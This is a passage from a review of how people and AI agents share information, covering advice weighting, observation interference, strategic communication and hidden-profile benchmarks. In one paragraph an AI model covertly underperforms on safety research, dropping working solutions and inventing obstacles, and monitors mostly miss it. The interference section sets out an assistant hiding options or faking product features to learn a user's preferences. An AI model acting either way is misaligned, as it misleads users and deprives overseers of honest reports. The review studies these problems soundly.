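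Constant advice may also lose its effect. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people tended to respond more to an algorithm's advice when they received it less often.

### Averaging when only one partner knows something

People often respond to advice by moving part of the way towards it. In a forecasting experiment with 69 people, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated that participants gave a weight of 0.65 to a recommendation from a company's AI and 0.55 to one from a personal AI or a human expert. Averaging makes sense if each source's reliability stays about the same from case to case, but it works badly if a person sometimes knows something important that the AI doesn't.

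Suppose an algorithm forecasts that a café will sell 100 sandwiches. The owner knows that a street festival will add 40 sales, and the algorithm has no information about festivals. If she averages her forecast of 140 with the algorithm's 100, she will make 20 sandwiches too few. On an ordinary day, when she has only a hunch that sales will reach 130, averaging gives 115, which is a worse forecast than the algorithm's 100. She should start from the algorithm's figure and adjust it only for information the algorithm lacks.

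Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) tested for this mistake in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Participants predicted demand for 20 products after seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, telling participants which factors the algorithm took into account cut the error by 25%, even though they could not see how it used them. In a third, encouraging participants to stop averaging and use only their private information to adjust the algorithm's prediction cut the error by 34%.

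So an assistant can help a good deal by stating what its advice leaves out. The owner can read "This forecast leaves out local events" in a second or two, and she then knows when to depart from the forecast. A long explanation of the forecasting method would take more of her time and might not mention festivals.

### Advice over several rounds

In a conversation, an assistant has several chances to talk a person out of a correct answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, let the user limit how often this can happen. For each problem, the person lists the answers she considers possible, the assistant replies with its own list, and they continue for as many rounds as she likes. The researchers define two errors:

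- *Counterfactual harm* occurs if the assistant leaves out the right answer when she already has it on her list.
- A *complementarity error* occurs if she has missed the right answer and the assistant fails to supply it.

The definitions of harm and complementarity error can vary. In the experiments, harm could occur in any round, while a complementarity error counted only in the last. The user sets a target rate for each type of error.

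The assistant includes an answer on its list if it considers the answer probable enough. Once the truth is known, an algorithm adjusts how probable is probable enough. With a target of 5% for harm, each harmful omission lowers the bar for answers on her list by 19 times as much as a problem without one raises it, so the rate settles at no more than one in 20. After T problems, it is guaranteed to be at most

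target + (1 + η)/(ηT)

where η sets the size of the adjustments. If η is 0.1, the limit is 6.1% after 1,000 problems but 16% after 100. The guarantee holds however the person behaves and however poor the AI's probabilities are.

Noorani and colleagues tested the method on 50 people in 1,000 interactions. Participants saw a cluttered image for one second and guessed a range of three numbers for how many shapes of a certain kind it contained. The assistant, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a noisy version of the image. With one setting of the targets, participants whose initial range included the right number abandoned it 35.3% of the time if the assistant's list omitted it, and 5.1% of the time if the list included it. With another setting, participants whose initial range missed the right number found it 35.8% of the time if the assistant listed it, and 6.4% of the time if it did not.

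The guarantee covers the assistant's list, not the person's final decision. An assistant could meet both targets by listing every possible answer, which would be useless. The method also needs a set of possible answers to choose from and feedback on the truth after each problem. It suits diagnosis better than planning a holiday, where nobody finds out how good the rejected hotels were.

### Why a helpful assistant might hide something

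Every assistant that summarises a web search decides what its user will not see. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, ask when an assistant with the same goal as the person would deliberately withhold or alter information. An action counts as *observation interference* if another action would have had the same effect on the world but left the person better informed. They identify three reasons for it:

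| Purpose of the interference | Can it be necessary if the person acts optimally? | What removes the need |
|---|---|---|
| To convey what the assistant knows | Yes | A way for the assistant to tell her directly |
| To find out what she wants | No | A way for her to state her preferences |
| To prevent a mistake | No | Better decisions on her part |

Suppose a programmer wants to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. She sees a list of available versions but doesn't know which will work with her other software. The assistant does, but it can convey what it knows only by removing versions from the list, so it should remove the incompatible ones. If one of four versions is compatible, this raises her chance of choosing correctly from 25% to 100%. She doesn't have to know that the assistant edited the list. If the assistant has no private information, there is always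 an optimal plan in which it hides nothing.

This is consistent with the theorem that more information never lowers the best joint payoff, even though the full list seems more informative than the edited one and leads to worse results, if the comparison covers the assistant's whole policy instead of a single action. The edited list depends on which versions are compatible, so someone who knows the policy can infer a fact from it that the full list does not contain. Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal plan never interferes when interference is judged by the whole policy. If the assistant switches to a more informative policy with the same effects on the world, the person can always blur the extra information herself and do as well as before.

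The assistant may also alter what a person sees in order to learn her preferences. Suppose she has to choose between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors. She slightly prefers one brand of processor, but cares much more about whether a computer has powerful graphics chips. The assistant will later have to choose a computer for her and doesn't know whether she wants those chips. If it makes one of the two computers look as if it has them, her choice will reveal whether she does. In principle, she could reveal this without being misled, by using her choice between the real computers as a code, but few people would think of doing so. Neither the code nor the trick is necessary if she can state her preference and the assistant can tell her what it knows. The theorem ignores the time it takes to state a preference, but this is usually a few seconds. The model also leaves out the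 trust the assistant would lose if she discovered the trick.

The remaining reason depends on human error and applies even if neither partner has private information. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose better options more often, but make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Suppose a programmer must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary states which is better, while the full manual also gives their values. With only the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly 98.2% of the time, so she gets an average value of 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time when the difference is 7 but only 73.1% of the time when it is 1, so her average falls to 3.86.

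The theorem on information covers only partners who follow an optimal plan, so it rules out neither this nor the harm to a traveller who counts reviews twice. But the summary's advantage is small here, and it depends on one theory of how people make mistakes. A stronger argument for the summary is that the manual might take half an hour to read.

An assistant that underestimates its user could take this reasoning too far. In a simulated shopping task, Emmons and colleagues found that when the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five products, in effect choosing for her. If she is a careful shopper, her knowledge then goes unused. The researchers suggest that assistants could disclose when they filter information and let users override the filter. A line such as "7 incompatible versions hidden, show all" would preserve most of the benefit and let her correct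 the assistant if it is wrong.

### When the partners want different things

All of these results assume a common payoff. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed how much information can be communicated when payoffs differ. In their model, an informed adviser sends a message to a person who then makes a decision. The message affects their payoffs only through that decision, the person cannot check it, and both know how far their interests diverge.

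Suppose a travel assistant knows how much extra a traveller should spend on a better hotel, while to her every amount from 0 to 100 euros is equally likely. The assistant earns a commission, so its preferred amount is 10 euros higher than the amount that is best for her. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between what she spends and the amount they prefer. If she believed the assistant's exact figures, it would add 10 euros to each. If she subtracted 10 to correct for this, it would add 20, and so on, so she cannot trust exact figures.

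A vaguer message can be credible. The most informative credible advice has two levels: "a little", for amounts below 30 euros, and "a lot", for amounts above. She responds by spending the average of the range, which is 15 euros for "a little" and 65 for "a lot". When the right amount is exactly 30, the assistant would like her to spend 40, which is 25 euros away from both 15 and 65. It therefore prefers to say "a little" when the right amount is below 30 and "a lot" when it is above, so it has no reason to lie.

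The number of credible levels falls as interests diverge. On this scale, the assistant can convey at most seven levels if it wants her to spend 1 euro too much, two if it wants her to spend 10 euros too much, and nothing if it wants 25 or more. More bandwidth would not help, because the limit comes from the conflict of interest.

Real assistants differ from the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's model. Developers may train them to be honest even when honesty loses a sale, and a traveller can check many of their statements, such as a fare. But she may be less protected than the person in the model, who knows how biased the adviser is and can allow for it. If she wrongly believes that her assistant shares her goal, she will accept its reports without allowing for bias.

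In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen the model drop solutions that worked and make up obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on making models more capable, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts, though it did not find the exact cause, and said the model would arguably have been right to refuse many such tasks openly. The company's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

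The finding concerns one model and an unusual kind of work, and OpenAI found almost no gap in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, the finding shows that a user can't always tell from an assistant's report whether a task was hard or the assistant held back. Comparing matched tasks can reveal the difference, but an ordinary user has no time to do that.

The traveller can still check the reports that matter most. Suppose the assistant tells her that no refundable rooms are left, and she would lose 60 euros if she believed this and it were false. Checking the hotel's website takes four minutes, or 2 euros' worth of her time, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the report is false exceeds one in 30. A link to the right page could cut the check to 20 seconds, which would make it worthwhile if that chance exceeded one in 360.

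## Experiments with partners who hold different parts of the information

To measure how much partners lose by having to communicate, researchers split the information a task requires between them, let them talk, and compare their result with that of one partner who has everything. It also helps to know how they do without talking. If they succeed 20% of the time without talking, 50% after talking and 80% with full information, talking has closed half of the gap:

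Share of gap closed = (after talking − without talking) / (full information − without talking)

The scores without talking and the scores with full information correspond only roughly to the no-message and pooled results, because real partners make mistakes even when they have every fact. The comparison can also reflect effects unrelated to communication. Two partners may do better because each can concentrate on part of the job. A partner with all the information has more to read and may overlook what matters. A language model whose training data included the task may not need a partner.

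### Groups that agree on the wrong answer

Suppose the traveller and her assistant are choosing between two equally priced hotels. Both know the same three advantages of hotel B. Each also knows two advantages of hotel A that the other does not. If all advantages count equally, each partner prefers B by three to two, but together they know four advantages of A, so A is better. If they start by stating their preferences, they will agree at once on the wrong hotel. Psychologists call this distribution of information a *hidden profile*.

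In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups to choose a candidate. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best one. When the researchers split the information so that each member's share favoured a weaker candidate, groups usually chose the wrong one.

Chance explains part of this. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact that only one knows. With two partners, the figures are 51% and 30%, so the problem should be smaller in pairs than in larger groups.

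In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. According to the summary in *Consilience* (2026), groups discussed much more common than unique information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that groups whose members held different facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the same facts. Groups that pooled more of their unique information tended to make better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56.

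A common payoff does not solve the problem. In an experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave all group members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but most groups still chose the worse option. Seeing all the facts is not always enough either. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people some facts about job candidates, then a record of a discussion that contained all the facts. People whose initial facts pointed to the wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one.

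### Language models that keep facts to themselves

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden profiles. In one of them, four agents have to choose where to evacuate a town's residents. The facts that all four know make the route over a bridge look safe. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water, but these two facts are alarming only when combined.

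The researchers gave three of the tasks to both people and GPT-4.1:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the information | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human groups | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| Groups of GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at reasoning from all the facts but worse at getting the facts into the discussion. Across all 65 tasks and 15 models, groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with full information averaged 80.7%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed 59% of its gap.

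Li and colleagues attached everything each agent knew to its first message to test whether agents were failing to share facts or failing to use them. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Asking agents to share was less effective. On the three original tasks, GPT-4.1 reached 36.7% accuracy when its instructions mentioned that agents might have different information, and 46.7% when told to share everything.

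A short routine worked much better. For two rounds, each agent stated one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks rose to 80%, although nobody had told the agents that their information differed. A traveller could do something similar by asking her assistant for the best argument against its choice before it books.

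These results probably overstate the loss in ordinary work. Most of the tasks came from a program that kept only those GPT-4.1 could solve with all the facts but not before discussion. Agents also did not know by default that the others had different information, whereas a traveller knows that her assistant has seen fares she hasn't. The groups also had at least three members, and pairs may do better, since discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than 1 point in groups of seven.

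In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used more realistic material, including contracts, company filings, medical papers and software. For each problem, they identified a minimal set of facts that together settled the answer and divided these facts among several agents. A coordinator questioned one agent at a time before deciding. Averaged over eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than when one model had all the facts. It fell by another 19.9 points when the agents had to find their facts in the source documents. Finding the relevant facts in one's own material can therefore be nearly as hard as passing them on. Most theoretical models leave out this difficulty because they assume that partners already know what they have observed.

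The agents needed only short messages. On two sets of legal problems, raising the limit on each message from 32 tokens to 128 (roughly 100 words) increased GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

### When a pair does as well as one partner with everything

In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, one player sees a bomb covered in puzzles and the other has the manual for solving them. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models play it. With the clock running, none of five models defused any of ten bombs, each with three or four puzzles. Ten pairs of people, about half of whom had never played, defused an average of 2.8. The comparison is rough because the people talked aloud while the models typed.

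The researchers then made the game easier, with one puzzle per bomb and a clock that stopped while the models were thinking. They also let single models play, with and without the manual. The figures are the share of bombs defused:

| Model that handles the bomb | Alone, no manual | Paired with any of the five models | Paired with a copy of itself | Alone, with the manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.4% | 31.5% | 39.1% | 40.0% |
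| GPT-5.2 | 23.6% | 30.7% | 38.2% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.8% | 20.5% | 20.9% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5 | 11.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% | 24.5% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9% | 8.9% | 12.7% | 13.6% |
| Average | 16.9% | 20.9% | 24.4% | 25.1% |

On average, pairs of the same model closed 91% of the gap between having no manual and having everything, compared with 49% across all pairings. This may be because a weak partner holds back a strong one, or because a model can more easily interpret descriptions from a copy of itself.

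Gemini is the exception, as it did worse with all the information than with a partner, whether or not the partner was a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 also did slightly worse alone than with its copy, by four bombs out of 110. Parekh and colleagues suggest that for Gemini, the benefit of dividing the roles outweighs the difficulty of communicating. Puzzles with several stages support this explanation. In one that requires players to remember earlier steps, pairs succeeded 35.2% of the time, compared with 24% for single models with the manual. The player with the bomb has to describe each step, which leaves a written record that both players can consult.

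Another problem is that the models could defuse some bombs without the manual. They defused 16.9%, compared with the 2.7% expected from random moves, presumably because their training data included the manual or discussions of the game. GPT-5.2 solved all ten puzzles of one type without it. Having the manual added only 8.2 percentage points on average, so the experiment could show little loss from splitting the information. The low scores with full information also suggest that the models struggled mainly with something else, such as keeping track of what had already happened.

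In a study of a simulated robot, Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025, *Emergence*) had a leader with full vision guide a follower to an object such as an apple. The follower could see only two metres ahead. The researchers call this setting "Asymmetric Assistive Reasoning". The leader itself reached the object in 35% of 100 tasks and the follower in 17%. They conclude that nearly half of the feasible plans failed because of poor communication. That share depends heavily on using the leader's own success rate as the baseline.

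But a single agent working alone with full vision succeeded only 16% of the time, and one with limited vision 11%, so communicating did not make the pair less successful than one agent alone. It is unclear why the leader did so much better than the single agent. Chance may also have played a large part. When the researchers reran failed tasks with double the step limit, the agent with limited vision solved seven more, but six of those took fewer steps than the original limit.

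Baek and colleagues also report that asking works better than instructing. The follower asked an average of 2.00 questions in successful attempts and 0.99 in failed ones, while the leader gave about 25 instructions in both. This is suggestive, but they do not report separate success rates for followers that could and could not ask. Something else, such as a clearer view of nearby landmarks, may have led to both the questions and the success. The information was also not fully split, because a single model played both roles and saw both sets of observations. It was only instructed not to use the leader's knowledge when playing the follower.

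### People working with an agent

People may be better than another model at making up for an agent's weaknesses. *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (2019) describes a game in which a human leader sent written instructions to a follower, who could not reply. Pairs scored 12.7 on average when the follower was human and 6.2 when it was a model. Leaders adapted to the model by shortening their instructions from 12.3 to 8.5 words (counting punctuation marks) and using about half as many different words.

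*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) studies two-way communication in a maze game. Two players took turns moving one piece to reach a treasure. Each saw different walls, and only one saw the treasure. The researchers recruited 150 people to play five rounds with another person, an agent that could exchange messages, or an agent that could not.

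People needed significantly fewer turns with the talking agent than with the silent one, but more than with another person. The agent used GPT-3.5 to reduce each message to one of nine categories, such as "left", "reject" or "question", so it kept at most about 3.2 bits of each message, but even this helped. When the person rejected a move, the agent recorded a wall there and planned around it.

The exception was the last round, in which a long wall blocked the direct way to the treasure. The talking agent did slightly worse than the silent one, and human pairs did much better than both. The researchers suspect that the players needed to agree on a route several moves ahead, while the agent could discuss only the next move. The agent also sent 17.6 messages per round to its human partner's 9.2, whereas people in human pairs sent about seven each. Because no player saw the whole maze, the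 experiment measures how much talking helped, but not how much better the players would have done with full information.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) uses a puzzle experiment to study the opposite problem, an agent that communicates too little of its uncertainty. The experiment relied on recordings in which a person described pieces of a pattern and a model had to find them among 24 similar pieces. The person could not see what the model picked.

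The researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the one the person meant. As instructions went from very detailed to vague, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the models' stated uncertainty rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits. Four bits is the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely pieces, which is a good reason to ask for clarification, but the models did so on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns. They were also poor at noticing when pieces looked alike. Adding similar pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% but barely changed the stated uncertainty.

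In the second part of the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the model had picked the right piece. When these readers saw only the model's original message, which often just repeated the person's description, they accepted 78% of wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece, and expressed doubt whenever the choice was wrong, readers accepted 36% of wrong choices and 74% of right ones.

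That improvement depended on knowing which choices were wrong. When the researchers used the model's uncertainty to decide where to express doubt, the warnings could do more harm than good. Given one wrong choice and one right one, the model was more uncertain about the wrong one only about 55% of the time. A precise description is a safer remedy because it lets the person spot a mistake that the model has missed. But the participants were judging recordings, and people may be more alert when a mistake would affect them.

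### When information arrives over several turns

In most conversations, the person supplies information a little at a time. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them the instructions one piece per turn. Performance was 39% lower on average than with the complete instructions. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models did almost as well as with the original text, so most of the loss came from spreading the instructions over several turns. Models tended to guess at missing details early, propose a full answer too soon and then stick to it. A person who notices this can start a new conversation with all the requirements in a single message.

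Other benchmarks divide the information or the controls between two parties. In *Decision-Oriented Dialogue* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), partners plan a day out, arrange flights or assign reviewers to papers. Early language models scored much lower than human assistants, even though their conversations were longer. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on mazes that each partner could only partly see. Many models that did well alone did much worse in pairs, and pairs often did better when the stronger model spoke first.

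The clearest progress is on τ²-bench (2025), where an agent has to help a simulated telephone customer who controls some of the settings. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 solved 97% of these tasks, whereas no model had exceeded 49% two months earlier. But the agent's task is to fix a fault, and it has a written policy to follow, so the benchmark is less like the traveller's problem, where nobody has listed what the assistant should find out.

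### Why exchanges fail

Failures in these experiments have five main causes:

| Cause | Example | Do newer or stronger models do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Not asking | A model guesses which pink piece the person means | Somewhat |
| Not telling | An agent never mentions the dam | Some do |
| Misreading a reference | A follower turns to its own left instead of the leader's | Unclear |
| Trusting a wrong message | An agent builds on its partner's mistake | Little evidence of it |
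| Not using what the partner said | Nobody connects the dam with the river level | Yes |

The evidence on asking is mixed. In the puzzle experiment, GPT-5 asked for clarification more often than GPT-4.1, but the newer GPT-5.5 asked no more often than GPT-5. Asking also works badly if the question is too narrow. In some of Park and colleagues' financial problems, one agent held nearly all the important facts. The coordinator almost always questioned that agent, but often about only one fact, and the agent answered only what it was asked. Replacing the question with "It is your turn to contribute" eliminated the extra loss from concentrating the facts in one agent. A person who doesn't know what her assistant has found should also ask an open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?"

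Whether models volunteer facts seems to depend more on the model family than on general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than other models on HiddenBench, and Li and colleagues observed that it pointed out when a fact was new to it and asked for more. Versions of GPT-5 reasoned well when given all the information, but in groups they did little better than the smaller, older GPT-4.1 Mini.

Partners struggle to refer to things they have no shared name for. In the bomb game, one puzzle requires players to describe unfamiliar symbols. Gemini and GPT-5.2 called one of them a smiley face, and Qwen called it a magnet. Pairs solved this puzzle 20.4% of the time, while single models that had the manual, and so didn't need to describe the symbols, solved it 42% of the time. Models also usually failed to notice when a description was ambiguous. The best model recognised the ambiguity 12.1% of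 the time when shown a picture and a question that could refer to several parts of it.

Park and colleagues measured two of the other causes by editing finished conversations and having a model make the final decision again. Adding sentences that correctly combined the agents' facts raised success by 15 to 18 percentage points when a Qwen3 model decided, but by only 6 to 8 points when GPT-5.5 did, evidently because GPT-5.5 needed less help combining the facts. Removing passages in which one agent had built on another's error brought smaller gains of 1 to 8 points. With the larger Qwen3 model's conversations, this gain was about as large when GPT-5.5 decided as when Qwen3 did, so using a stronger model for the final decision did not make up for errors in the conversation.

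Agents with no useful information can lower accuracy even more. One set of tax problems included agents that had background documents to read but none of the important facts. The final decision was right 21.2% of the time with these agents' messages and 68.9% of the time without them, although the important facts were available in both cases. The experiment does not show whether the extra messages were misleading or just distracting.

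Training can change how agents communicate. Park and colleagues trained a small model on questions about commercial contracts, rewarding it only for the quality of the final decision. After training, the coordinator questioned every agent in all cases, up from 81%, and its score rose from 12% to 22%. It also questioned every agent about merger agreements, which were not part of its training, but its score there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.
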